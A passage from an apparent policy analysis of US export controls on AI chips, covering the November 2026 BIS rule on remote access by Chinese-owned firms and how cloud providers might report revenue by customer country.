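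BIS already sets such conditions on the chips it allows China to buy. Under a January rule in the Federal Register (2026), a licence depends partly on the Chinese buyer having "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. A Chinese cloud company that buys chips this way therefore has to screen its customers.

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS directly control the use of advanced chips over the internet where this threatened US national security or foreign policy. The House passed the bill in January 2026, and Senator McCormick has sponsored a Senate version. Avellar and Grunewald described the legislation as still under consideration in mid-2026. BIS then acted without it by attaching the licence requirement to the chips instead of the rental.

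### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the BIS press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's current term for AI. The rule's stated aim is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing chip restrictions.

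The law firm Wiley notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the rule narrows BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions on cloud computing without entirely overturning them. Renting out computing power is still not an export in itself, but supplying the chips or putting them to a new use can require a licence.

Suppose a Taiwanese server maker is about to ship 1,000 B200s to a data centre in Japan. Chips can normally go to Japan without a licence. Under the new section of the export regulations, § 744.24, the server maker needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS will decide applications case by case.

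The licence requirement can also apply when the chips stay where they are. If the data centre buys its chips for Japanese customers and later rents a significant share of them to Tencent, that change of use counts as a transfer within Japan, and whoever makes the transfer needs a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, this is true even if whoever makes the transfer took no part in the original sale. Putting the chips in a foreign-made server does not remove the requirement, because the rule lacks the usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of US content.

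#### How large a rental needs a licence

A rental is significant if it exceeds 12,000,000 TPP (total processing performance), the measure of computing power in US export rules. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. According to Nvidia's specifications, an H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800.

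| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips that reach 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 15,800 | about 760 |
| B200, in eight-chip servers | about 36,000 | about 333 |
| B200, in 72-chip racks | about 40,000 | about 300 |

A customer could therefore rent at most four 72-chip racks without exceeding the threshold. INF Tech's 32 racks come to about 92 million TPP, nearly eight times the threshold. The 36,000 Blackwell chips that ByteDance plans to use in Malaysia would exceed it more than a hundredfold.

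This threshold is much lower than those people discussed in 2023. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would need about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the level at which Biden's order on AI required developers to report a training run. But the 2023 threshold counts all the operations used to train one model, however long that takes, while the new rule counts the capacity available at one time, so a company could keep 700 H100s for five years and never need a licence.

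The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster explains that data centres are linked if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. INF Tech could have stayed within the limit by renting four racks at each of eight unlinked sites. Splitting the chips up this way would work poorly for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. The split would matter much less for answering users' questions, since each site could run its own copy of a finished model.

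It is less clear whether the threshold applies to each Chinese customer or to all of them together. In the background to the rule, BIS refers to computing power provided to "an entity" with a D:5 headquarters or parent, while Morrison Foerster writes of "companies". If each customer has a separate allowance, a data centre could rent 700 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies without a licence. If the allowance is shared, the second such customer would take the data centre over the limit. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up computing power to be important subjects for public comment, which is open until 19 January 2027.

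#### Who counts as a Chinese customer

The ultimate-parent test that already applied to chip sales now applies to rentals too, so a company cannot avoid the rule by renting through a foreign subsidiary. Using an unrelated intermediary should not work either, since the rule covers "direct or indirect" access. If the press reports about Tencent are right, NauNau's role as intermediary in the Datasection contract would not matter, as long as the firm that needed the licence knew who the client was.

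Data centres and chip exporters must check their customers carefully, including for any direct or indirect ownership or control from a D:5 country or Macau. This comes close to a know-your-customer rule, and it applies to foreign firms that the 2024 proposal would have left out. But a data centre that checks its customers and concludes that it doesn't need a licence has no duty under § 744.24 to tell BIS what it found, so BIS will hear mainly from firms that apply for one.

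There is an exception for "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products online shops display and which posts social media users see. BIS considers these less of a threat to national security. The exception could be very valuable to ByteDance, which relies on recommendations for its main products but also develops large AI models. Both kinds of work can run on the same chips. A provider that relied on ByteDance's own account of its work would have the problem that Egan and Heim described in 2023. A provider that wanted proof might have to inspect work that customers expect it to leave alone.

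#### Rentals that had already begun

A data centre that was already providing significant computing power to such companies before the rule appeared must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue doing so. Otherwise it will "face future export restrictions". The provider must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it, so meeting the deadline also depends on how quickly BIS processes the application.

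The threat is serious for a company like Datasection, which wants to keep buying new chips, but weaker for an owner that has all the chips it needs and a Chinese customer under contract for another five years. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier arrangements "contestable".

#### The five added countries

The rule also requires a licence for any shipment of the controlled chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. BIS considers the risk of chip diversion unusually high in these countries. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries, and the administration is threatening import restrictions, tighter limits on chips and other measures against governments that tolerate evasion.

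The requirement does not apply to chips for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, as long as the firm exporting, re-exporting or transferring the chips reports to BIS. An American cloud provider can therefore keep equipping a data centre in Malaysia without applying for a licence each time. It would still need a licence under § 744.24 to rent a significant share of that data centre to ByteDance.

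These reports are the part of the rule most like a regular disclosure duty, but they come from the supplier. A server maker knows what it shipped to an American company's site in Johor, but it would not normally know who rented the chips a year later. The reports should help BIS keep track of chips in the five countries and would be useful alongside country totals, but they can't replace those totals.

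### What the licences leave uncounted

Supporters of country totals can reply that licences will show BIS only the rentals that need one. Some Chinese rentals will be too small to need a licence, and others won't need one because they take place inside the United States. The rule does leave both gaps, but they differ considerably in size.

Rentals below the threshold probably leave a modest gap. King's lower bound for Chinese rentals was 670,000 H100-equivalents. Reaching that figure with rentals of 760 H100s each, all at the limit, would take about 880 rentals. There may well be hundreds of smaller customers, but the known deals involve thousands or tens of thousands of chips, so small rentals seem unlikely to account for most of the total. The gap would widen if large customers started splitting their rentals among unlinked sites. Licence applications would not reveal this, because nobody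 would have applied, but the country totals would show that revenue from China had not fallen.

The gap inside the United States could be much larger. Like the earlier controls, the rule does not cover chips that stay in the country, even if a provider in Virginia rents all of them to Tencent. The licence requirement applies only when there is an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country. BIS describes the new restrictions as applying to "overseas data centers", although the background to the rule also refers to data centres "wherever located". Capacity in Virginia might count toward the threshold of a linked foreign data centre, but it would not need a licence by itself.

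The rule may push Chinese customers toward American data centres, because the alternatives abroad now require permission. If Tan is right, fear of US intelligence agencies will deter some of them, but others may decide they would rather rent and be watched than not rent at all. The Remote Access Security Act could give BIS power over such rentals, but unless it becomes law, neither the licence applications nor the shipment reports would show this shift.

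The measures would treat four possible Chinese rentals quite differently:

| Rental to a Chinese company | 2024 proposal | November 2026 rule | Country totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,304 Blackwell chips in Jakarta, owned by an Indonesian firm | Not covered | Licence needed | Included |
| 20,000 chips in Virginia, owned by a US provider | Identity check, and a report if the customer trains a covered model | No licence needed | Included |
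| 700 H100s in Osaka, owned by a Japanese firm | Not covered | Below the threshold | Included |
| 5,000 chips in Osaka, used only for product recommendations | Not covered if the owner is Japanese | Exempt | Included |

The last column assumes that both foreign buyers and US firms have to report, and that each provider assigns the customer to China. Even then, all four rentals would go into the same total, which wouldn't distinguish the product recommendations from the other three.

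Supporters of licensing could fairly answer that they never aimed for a complete count, because they care most about the large clusters that can train advanced models. When such a cluster is abroad, BIS should now get the customer's name, the size of the rental and a chance to refuse it. A country total gives only a rough idea of size, after the fact.

But if there were few license applications, the reason would be hard to determine. Chinese companies may have stopped renting, moved to the United States, split their rentals into small ones, or found owners willing to ignore the rule. Country totals would help tell the first three apart, though an owner that broke the licensing rule would probably misreport its revenue too. The firms that now have to trace their customers' ultimate parent companies could use the same test to prepare the totals, so each provider would need only one definition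 of a Chinese customer.

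## The case against new reporting duties

Most published objections to government oversight of cloud rentals target identity checks or limits on Chinese access. Some apply equally to reporting revenue by country, but others matter much less if the government only collects revenue totals and does not interfere with rentals.

BSA (2024), a trade association for software companies including Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, objected to reporting something close to a country total. It asked for the description of foreign customer bases and the customer count to be dropped from the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal. It argued that individual attackers, not groups of customers, carry out cyberattacks, so broad figures would not help to stop them. It also said that collecting the figures would "undermine trust" in US providers and in American business generally.

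The first argument is sound for hacking, since an attacker may need only one rented server. It is much weaker for chip controls, because they aim to limit how much advanced computing power China has, and adding up rentals is a reasonable way to measure that. BSA also gave no reason why customers would distrust a provider for disclosing how much it earns in each country. Nvidia already publishes such figures and has not obviously lost buyers over them, though its buyers have few alternatives.

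BSA preferred that foreign customers report their own computing use to the US government, with the provider checking only that they had done so. It suggested a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. At 40% utilisation, Datasection's 15,000 Blackwell chips would reach that in about 11 weeks, but INF Tech's 2,304 would need more than 16 months. The scheme would also depend on Chinese companies disclosing their use to the US government, and those that rent through an intermediary may not want to.

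### Whether customers would leave

The industry's most common objection was that customers would leave. Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud provider, warned of "potentially driving customers to foreign cloud infrastructure providers" (Friedman, 2024, *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*). The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members are mostly small and medium-sized firms, expected foreign rivals to gain because they could keep their simpler sign-up processes and charge less. Voci (2024) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that Chinese cloud companies were already selling below cost in emerging markets to win customers.

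These filings were about a scheme in which every foreign customer would have had to prove its identity and disclose its owners. Providers could calculate country totals from existing invoices without asking customers for anything, so a Brazilian bank, for example, would have very little reason to change provider. The objection would be more serious if only US firms had to report, because a rival in Tokyo could then advertise that it didn't report. Requiring foreign buyers to report too would remove that advantage, provided the United States could enforce the duty abroad.

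The 2024 checks never took effect, so there is no record of customers leaving because of them. A rough comparison is the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that made it easier for US courts to obtain data held on overseas servers for serious criminal investigations. The law caused a political backlash in France, but Amazon, Microsoft and Google still had about two thirds of the world market for rented computing infrastructure in 2024, according to *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024). Their share might have been higher without the law, but there was clearly no mass departure, and giving courts access to a customer's data is far more intrusive than reporting a revenue total.

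Chinese customers have more reason to worry about being counted. But when the United States stopped selling them its best chips, many went to great lengths to keep using them, and some sent engineers to Malaysia with hard drives full of data. Such companies are unlikely to give up Nvidia chips just because their spending appears in a quarterly total.

### What Tencent and Alibaba said about the November limits

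The November 2026 rule was a much harder test because it threatened to take the chips away. Tencent and Alibaba reported earnings within days of the announcement.

James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, told analysts that the company saw no impact on its cloud business, which mainly runs finished models for customers. Tencent could do this work on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. Martin Lau, its president, however, expected a delay in training the next version of Hunyuan, Tencent's main AI model, according to Ganglani (2026), in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*.

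Alibaba kept its target of $100 billion in annual cloud revenue from outside customers by 2030, but its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the rule would affect the following year's products and services. Alibaba's AI and cloud revenue had just grown 53% in a year, and Wu suggested cloud growth could slow to between 30% and 45% before returning to 50% or more by 2028. Chan reported that Alibaba also warned the rule could affect its plans for data centres abroad.

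Wu said that chips from T-Head, Alibaba's chip division, could already train very large models, but did not expect production to increase substantially until 2027 or 2028. Wu also said it was too early to know how the restrictions would affect Alibaba's Qwen models.

Executives have good reason to reassure investors, so their admissions of delay are probably more informative than their confidence in Chinese chips. Together, the statements suggest that Chinese companies can move much of their everyday AI work to domestic chips fairly soon, but will find it harder to replace Nvidia for training.

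Another objection is that restrictions encourage China to replace American technology. Lau expected US controls to "speed up" China's chip industry and said all Chinese companies would eventually have to rely on it. A reporting duty would encourage this much less, because the chips would remain available. Some customers could still switch if they took the duty as a sign of further restrictions.

Data centres outside China might also switch to Chinese chips. Tan describes a concern that the cost of vetting customers will lead foreign owners to do so, and that their countries will then adopt Chinese technical standards. Tan also notes that Chinese suppliers have a severe shortage of chips to export, so few owners could switch soon. The risk will grow if Chinese production rises as Wu expects.

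### What a total can reveal

A reporting duty can harm customers even if it restricts nothing. Suppose a provider has two Chinese customers and publishes a China total of $50 million for the quarter. A customer that paid $30 million can work out that the other paid $20 million. If the second customer then leaves, the first can infer that from the next total.

Reporting GPU-hours alongside revenue would reveal still more. If a provider rents 10,000 chips of one model to a single customer for a 91-day quarter, it supplies about 21.8 million GPU-hours. If its revenue from that customer is $65.5 million, anyone who sees both figures can calculate a price of $3 per GPU-hour. A competitor could then offer $2.90, and the provider's other customers could demand the $3 rate.

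Reporting confidentially to BIS, or leaving revealing figures out of public tables, would prevent most of this. But large rentals often come from one or two customers, so outside researchers might lose some of the most useful numbers.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition raised a related problem about resellers, whose customer lists are commercially valuable. A reseller that gives its list to the owner of the servers makes it easier for the owner to approach those customers directly. Under the 2024 proposal, resellers would have passed some customer information to server owners. Reporting only country totals can avoid this if each reseller reports its own revenue directly to BIS.

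BSA also argued that reporting customers to the government would conflict with the Stored Communications Act, a US privacy law. With some exceptions, the act bars providers from giving the government customers' records without a subpoena, court order or warrant. The objection is strongest when a report names a customer. It seems weak for a total covering hundreds of customers, but stronger for a total that reflects only one company's bill.

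### Allies and host governments

In April 2024, eleven trade associations, including the technology group CCIA and groups for Japanese electronics firms and German industry, warned the Commerce Department in a joint letter that customers abroad might think US providers were collecting personal information for law enforcement (CCIA, 2024). They asked the department to consider requiring reports on AI training only for countries of concern. According to Allison and Triolo, a group of French AI experts had already told President Macron that the US plans threatened privacy and trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance".

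Reporting country totals would require no personal information, which answers part of this complaint. But if the duty covered foreign buyers, it could still cause resentment by extending American authority to many more foreign firms than the 2024 proposal did, even though it would require less detail about each customer. Datasection, for example, would have to tell the US government how much it earned from customers in Japan, Australia and every other country.

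Requiring figures only for China and the other D:5 countries would reduce the resentment. Voci proposed a similar limit for identity checks, or at least an exemption for customers in allied countries. For country totals, such a limit would create a serious gap. If Datasection counted the NauNau contract as Japanese revenue, its report would omit the contract. A compromise would be to combine all other countries in one row but keep the separate column for customers that rent the capacity out to others. BIS would then not receive a breakdown of business between allies.

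Companies could also report to their own governments, which would share selected information. Allison and Triolo suggested this for AI developers that train large models, partly because allies would find it easier to accept. Malaysia may create something similar for data centres. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reported that, shortly before the US rule appeared, Malaysia's government was considering a law to monitor data centres' operations, including their use of high-performance chips.

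However, a host government may not want to look closely at cloud providers' customers, because doing so could deter investment. Mustaffa (2026) reported in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* that data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, or 123.5 billion ringgit. A former manager of a Malaysian data centre project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen" because of the November rule. That is one unnamed person's estimate, and it concerns a restriction rather than a reporting duty. But a property consultant also told Mustaffa that projects heavily dependent on Chinese customers could have trouble raising money. If governments published each provider's China total, lenders would know which projects those were, so even a simple reporting duty could make some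 of them more expensive to finance.

So far, the two governments have cooperated with the November rule more than they have protested it. Malaysia's trade minister said that data centre operators should comply (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). He also asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and how they applied to services for third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026).

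Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the country does not enforce other countries' export controls but can facilitate American checks on companies there. Singapore had done so in June 2025, when BIS inspected goods and documents at Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, according to *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026). The United States put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist 17 months later, while both countries were investigating whether it had diverted Nvidia chips to China.

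Both governments have just accepted a licence requirement, which suggests that they would tolerate a revenue report, a much smaller demand. Their cooperation doesn't prove that they welcome US oversight, because they want to keep buying American chips.

Singapore also has reason to be wary of published country figures. In 2025, it accounted for 22% of Nvidia's reported revenue, but only 1% of the chips were in use there. Wong explained that most of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. Someone who saw only the revenue figure might think Singapore was hiding many chips. Publishing cloud revenue by country could raise similar suspicions about any country where intermediaries sign contracts for customers elsewhere.

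### Retaliation and political pressure

China has retaliated against export controls before. In 2025, the United States extended its controls to subsidiaries majority-owned by restricted Chinese companies. China responded with sweeping limits on exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, although US tariffs also contributed to that decision. The two sides then suspended their measures for a year. Tan warns that China could use this leverage again, since it makes 93% of the world's rare-earth magnets, which the US defence industry needs.

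Beijing has called the November 2026 rule "economic coercion", according to Chan. But both disputes were about restrictions. China would have less reason to retaliate against a rule that counted rentals without restricting them, unless it expected the count to lead to further limits.

That expectation would be reasonable, because members of Congress who want stricter controls could cite a large official figure. But large unofficial figures are already circulating. Chan noted that in October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated that remote access could provide about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Keeping the real total secret would leave politicians to argue from estimates like this one. The official number could also be lower, which would help those who think the problem is exaggerated.

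Tan notes that INF Tech's chips were enough to adapt an advanced model but far too few to train a new one, and that the scale of access for individual renters remains uncertain. A national total of cloud revenue from China would not resolve that uncertainty, because it would not show the size of individual rentals. Separate totals for each provider would help a little more, because a provider's China total is the most that any one customer there could have spent with it.

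The Chinese government could also read a published table. Tan writes that Beijing increasingly requires technology companies to use domestic chips. If the table showed heavy spending on American chips, Beijing might press those companies harder to stop, and US providers would lose customers. This is a reason to keep the figures confidential, or at least not to publish them by provider.

### Intelligence and leverage

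Some analysts would leave remote access open because it could help US intelligence agencies watch Chinese AI developers. If a developer moves from an American provider's servers to chips in China, the agencies may lose that source. Tan considers the value of this intelligence an open question, and there is little public evidence on it.

Reporting country totals would preserve cloud rentals as a source of intelligence. A Chinese company that already rents from an American provider has accepted the risk of surveillance, so adding its bill to a national total should hardly matter to it. Identity checks are more likely to scare it away, and a ban would end the rental altogether.

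The other argument, made by Tan, is that cutting off cloud access early would weaken Washington's bargaining power. It would gain a little time, but Washington could no longer threaten to cut off access later, when Chinese AI might be more dangerous. Washington has already used much of this leverage on data centres abroad through the November rule. It can still bargain with rentals inside the United States and with the licences that BIS can now grant or refuse.

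A threat to end those rentals is useful only if China would miss them, which is easy to misjudge from the available estimates. If each H100-equivalent rents for $2 an hour all year, ChinaTalk's range for Chinese rentals worldwide is worth about $10 billion to $32 billion a year. Negotiators offering to keep access open in return for rare earths would want to know which end of that range is closer to the truth, and how much of the money goes to US providers.

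## Which country a cloud customer belongs to

Before a provider can total its revenue by country, it has to decide which country each customer belongs to. Supporters of country totals point out that every invoice already has an address, while people who want stricter measures point out that Chinese companies often rent through foreign subsidiaries and intermediaries, so the address may well be in Singapore or Tokyo. The rule for assigning customers to countries can shift billions of dollars of reported revenue from one country to another without any change in who uses the chips.

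There are five main candidates:

- **Billing address:** the country to which the provider sends its invoices
- **Contracting company:** the country where the company that signed the contract is registered
- **User:** the country where the people running programs on the chips are sitting
- **Headquarters:** the country where the contracting company has its head office
- **Ultimate parent:** the country where the company at the top of the ownership chain has its head office

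The choice of rule makes no difference for most customers. A Brazilian bank whose engineers work in São Paulo counts as Brazilian under all five rules. The results differ for multinational groups and for anyone who rents through an intermediary.

### One rental under five rules

Suppose a group based in Shenzhen owns a subsidiary that is registered and run in Singapore. The subsidiary rents AI chips in a Malaysian data centre from a Japanese reseller for $24 million a quarter. The reseller rents the chips from their Malaysian owner for $20 million a quarter. The subsidiary has its invoices sent to an accounts office in Dubai, and the engineers who use the chips work in Shenzhen.

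| Rule | Malaysian owner reports $20 million from | Japanese reseller reports $24 million from |
|---|---|---|
| Billing address | Japan | United Arab Emirates |
| Contracting company | Japan | Singapore |
| User | China, if the owner can tell who logs in | China |
| Headquarters | Japan | Singapore |
| Ultimate parent | Japan | China |

Under the ultimate-parent rule, the Chinese group appears only in the reseller's report. If the reseller doesn't have to report, the whole rental counts as Japanese. Malaysia does not appear in the table, so the separate count of chips by host country is still needed.

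The user rule works best here, but it is the easiest to get around. A provider usually has to infer users' locations from their internet addresses, and a customer can disguise those by routing its traffic through another country. Users can also travel, as Chinese engineers did when they flew to Malaysia with hard drives in March 2025. The user rule would have assigned their work to Malaysia. It would also count an American carmaker's laboratory in Shanghai as Chinese, whereas the ultimate-parent rule would count it as American.

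The contracting-company and headquarters rules assign the same country to the Singapore subsidiary, but not to companies registered in tax havens. Tencent and Alibaba are registered in the Cayman Islands. If either parent company signed a contract itself, the contracting-company rule would assign the revenue to the Cayman Islands and the headquarters rule to China.

The ultimate-parent rule can also attribute too much revenue to China. Volvo Cars is Swedish, but the Chinese group Geely owns a majority of it. If Volvo's engineers in Gothenburg rented chips to simulate crashes, the revenue would go into the China total. This is reasonable for checking export controls, since BIS applies the same test when it decides who needs a licence, but it would inflate an estimate of how much computing power Chinese AI developers have.

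### Nvidia's sales to Singapore

Nvidia has published the same year's revenue under two of these rules, so it is possible to see how much the choice matters.

In its annual report for the year to 26 January 2025, Nvidia assigned revenue to countries by customers' billing location. Singapore ranked second, after the United States, with $23.7 billion, or 18% of total revenue. Two years earlier the figure had been $2.3 billion. But shipments to Singapore were worth less than 2% of total revenue, or at most about $2.6 billion. At least $21 billion of the revenue assigned to Singapore was therefore for products that went elsewhere. Nvidia explained in a footnote that customers used Singapore to centralise their invoicing.

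Singapore's share rose further, to 22% in the quarter to July 2025, according to the filing quoted by Wccftech. Wccftech added that some of this was gaming revenue, because several graphics card makers have operations there.

One quarter later, Nvidia began assigning revenue by the location of customers' headquarters, which it believed gave "a better representation of the geographic profile of our revenue". It also recalculated its figures for earlier years. The table compares the original figures for the year to January 2025 with the new ones from Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026).

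| Country | By billing location ($ billion) | By headquarters ($ billion) | Change ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.3 | 77.5 | +16.2 |
| Taiwan | 20.6 | 23.6 | +3.0 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 17.1 | 25.0 | +7.9 |
| Singapore and all others | 31.6 | 4.4 | −27.2 |
| Total | 130.5 | 130.5 | 0 |

Most of the revenue reassigned from Singapore and the smaller markets went to the United States, which fits Nvidia's explanation about invoicing. But the reassignment also raised reported sales to China by 46%, with no change in actual purchases. Sales to China had grown 66% from the year before when counted by billing location, but had doubled when counted by headquarters, so the old rule would have given a considerably weaker signal of a sudden increase in Chinese demand.

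The $7.9 billion is a net figure, so Chinese-headquartered customers must have been invoiced for at least that much outside mainland China and Hong Kong. Nvidia's revenue includes gaming chips and other products under looser export rules, and some of the buyers probably built them into computers for sale elsewhere, so the figure is not evidence of chip diversion. But it suggests that cloud revenue based on billing addresses could substantially understate Chinese rentals, since Chinese companies would presumably pay for chips and cloud rentals through the same foreign offices.

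The new rule also has a weakness, now most visible in Taiwan. In the year to January 2026, Nvidia assigned $42.3 billion to Taiwan-headquartered customers, many of which build servers for other companies. Nvidia estimates in *Segment Information* that 76% of the data-centre part of this revenue was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe. The other 24% could be worth as much as $10 billion, and the note does not break it down by country.

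The published figures are based only on where Nvidia's direct customers are headquartered. But Nvidia estimates how much of its revenue comes from indirect customers, using purchase orders, product specifications and its own sales data. In late 2025 it estimated that one AI company had contributed a "meaningful amount" of Nvidia's revenue by renting from cloud firms that used Nvidia chips. If Nvidia can make that estimate, a cloud provider should often be able to make one too, because it is closer to the renter.

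### How banks count foreign loans

Bank supervisors have a similar problem with loans. American banks report how much foreigners owe them, country by country, on the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council's form FFIEC 009. Supervisors use the figures to judge how badly trouble in a particular country would hurt the banks, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *FFIEC 009/FFIEC 009a*.

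Suppose a US bank lends $50 million to a carmaker's subsidiary in Thailand, and the Japanese parent formally guarantees the loan. If the subsidiary can't pay, the bank will collect from the parent. Reporting the loan only under Thailand would exaggerate what the bank could lose in a Thai crisis, but reporting it only under Japan would hide that the bank lends in Thailand.

The form therefore has both. Under the instructions from FFIEC (2009), a bank first lists its claims by "immediate counterparty", meaning the direct borrower. It then records the claims that guarantees and similar arrangements move from one country to another, and finally lists its claims by "ultimate risk", meaning whoever would have to pay in the end. For each foreign country the figures have to satisfy an equation:

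Claims by ultimate risk = claims by direct borrower − claims moved out + claims moved in

For Thailand that is 50 − 50 + 0 = 0, and for Japan it is 0 − 0 + 50 = 50. The two counts can assign a loan to different countries, but both include it.

Other countries collect similar figures. The New York Fed's *Country Exposure Report (FFIEC 009) Presentation* (2006) explained that regulators were changing the US form to match them. The Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, combines such figures from many countries in its consolidated banking statistics. It also publishes one set by direct borrower and another by the party that ultimately bears the risk.

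The second count would be harder for cloud providers than it is for banks. A bank keeps a signed guarantee on file because it may need to use it. Banks generally don't assign a loan to the parent's country because of ownership alone, so they can often fill in the form without investigating who owns the borrower. A cloud provider has no such guarantee to consult. It also has little commercial reason to find out who owns a customer that pays on time, and some customers would prefer that it not know.

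Even banks still argue about when a claim should be counted under a different country. The Institute of International Bankers, a trade association for foreign banks in the United States, told regulators that flaws in the country exposure form distort the data and lead to disproportionate requirements, according to FindKnowDo's *IIB Urges Bank Regulators to Revise FFIEC Country Exposure Reporting Framework*. The Bank Policy Institute, another industry group, wants regulators to recognise the transfer of risk in certain short-term loans secured by securities (FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute Recommends Changes to Country Exposure Reporting Forms*). If the government used cloud totals to decide who needs a closer look, cloud firms would probably contest the definitions too.

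### A cloud report with both counts

A cloud report could use the same layout, replacing the borrower with the contracting company and the guarantor with the ultimate parent. Here is how the Japanese reseller from the earlier example might complete it, with some other customers added.

| Customer country | By contracting company ($ million) | Moved out | Moved in | By ultimate parent ($ million) |
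|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Singapore | 28 | 27 | 0 | 1 |
| China | 2 | 0 | 24 | 26 |
| Parent unknown | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 60 | 27 | 27 | 60 |

The reseller can fill in the first column from its contracts, and two firms with the same customers should get the same result. The last column depends on ownership research, which some firms will do badly. If the reseller had missed the Shenzhen parent, its China total would have been only $2 million, but BIS would still have seen $28 million from Singapore and could have asked about it.

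Without a row for unknown parents, a provider would have to guess the parent's country, and the easiest guess is the country in the contract. If a firm put half its revenue in this row, BIS would learn that the firm doesn't know who the parents of those customers are.

The Malaysian owner would report $20 million from Japan in both main columns, because its customer really is a Japanese company. Checking who owns that company wouldn't reveal the Chinese group, so the report also needs the column for revenue from customers that rent the capacity out to others.

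### Two Californian companies with Chinese owners

On 25 November 2026, six days after the BIS rule on remote access took effect, Josh Boswell reported in CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) on two Chinese-owned companies, RiCloud AI and Aivres (the server maker in the INF Tech deal). Both are useful tests of the ultimate-parent rule, and RiCloud is the much easier case.

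RiCloud is a data-centre firm in San Jose. Faisal (2026) writes in *CBS Investigation*, a summary of the findings, that it became an Nvidia partner in December 2025, about ten weeks after it was incorporated, and that Nvidia classifies sales to it as domestic. Its parent, Yuxing InfoTech Investment Holdings, is headquartered in Shenzhen and listed on the stock market in Hong Kong. The ultimate-parent rule would assign RiCloud to China, while the contracting-company and headquarters rules, and presumably the billing-address rule, would assign it to the United States.

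The US authorities have not accused RiCloud or Yuxing of any violation, according to Kommersant's *CBS* (2026). The ultimate-parent test for chip sales did not apply to the sale to San Jose because the test covers only destinations outside the United States. BIS confirmed this on 31 May 2026, according to CM Trade Law, a blog by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

RiCloud also rents out chips, so it would have to file its own report. This year it agreed to lease 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese company previously known for importing whisky, for $120 million. RiCloud would enter that revenue under Taiwan. Because the form covers only customers, it would not show that RiCloud itself belongs to a Chinese group. Adding a line at the top of the form for the provider's own ultimate parent would fix this.

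Aivres is harder to classify because published accounts disagree about who owns it. *Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners* (Deutscher, 2026) and Asia Times both call it a subsidiary of Inspur, but PC Gamer, in its account of the INF Tech deal, reported that Inspur owned only a third of Aivres's parent. According to Kommersant, Aivres was itself called Inspur until it changed its name after the United States blacklisted companies in the Inspur group in March 2023. The ultimate-parent rule makes Aivres Chinese if Inspur controls it, but may not if Inspur holds only a third of the parent and has no other means of control.

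In the nearly two years to February 2026, Aivres shipped at least $5.6 billion of goods to Southeast Asia, according to a *New York Times* investigation that Asia Times summarised. Machines with Blackwell chips accounted for over $3 billion of that. The newspaper found that the servers' end users were Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Alibaba. Aivres would not owe a cloud revenue report for these sales, because it was selling servers. The firms that bought the servers and rented them out would owe one, and Kommersant identifies two of them as Megaspeed and Aolani. If they reported accurately, their reports would show the Chinese revenue regardless of who owned Aivres.

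### Minority stakes

"Ultimate parent" suggests a single company at the top, and many companies don't have one. Suppose three unrelated Chinese investors each own 20% of a Singapore cloud customer, and its Singaporean founder owns the other 40%. Chinese investors hold 60% in total, but none of them is the customer's parent, so the ultimate-parent rule would count it as Singaporean.

BIS could lower the threshold, perhaps to the 25% that Egan and Heim used for beneficial owners. But at that level a customer can have qualifying owners in up to four countries, and a table of country totals must assign each dollar to one country. Splitting the revenue in proportion to ownership would make the totals add up, but they would mean very little, because a Chinese investor who owns 30% of a company does not use 30% of its chips.

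It would work better for each provider to keep such customers under the country of their headquarters and report on a separate line how much revenue came from companies in which D:5 investors together held at least 25%. In the example, all of the customer's spending would appear on that line, and the China total would not change. The November rule already requires data centres to look for such ownership, so some of them will have the information.

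Shareholdings alone don't show who controls a company. A Chinese investor with a 10% stake might appoint most of the directors, or lend the company nearly all of its money. A reporting rule that covered every such arrangement would require providers to make a legal judgement about each customer, and two careful providers could reach different conclusions about the same customer.

### Shell companies

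A company can also be Chinese in every practical sense but have no Chinese shareholders on paper. The ultimate-parent rule is least reliable against customers who have arranged their ownership to avoid it.

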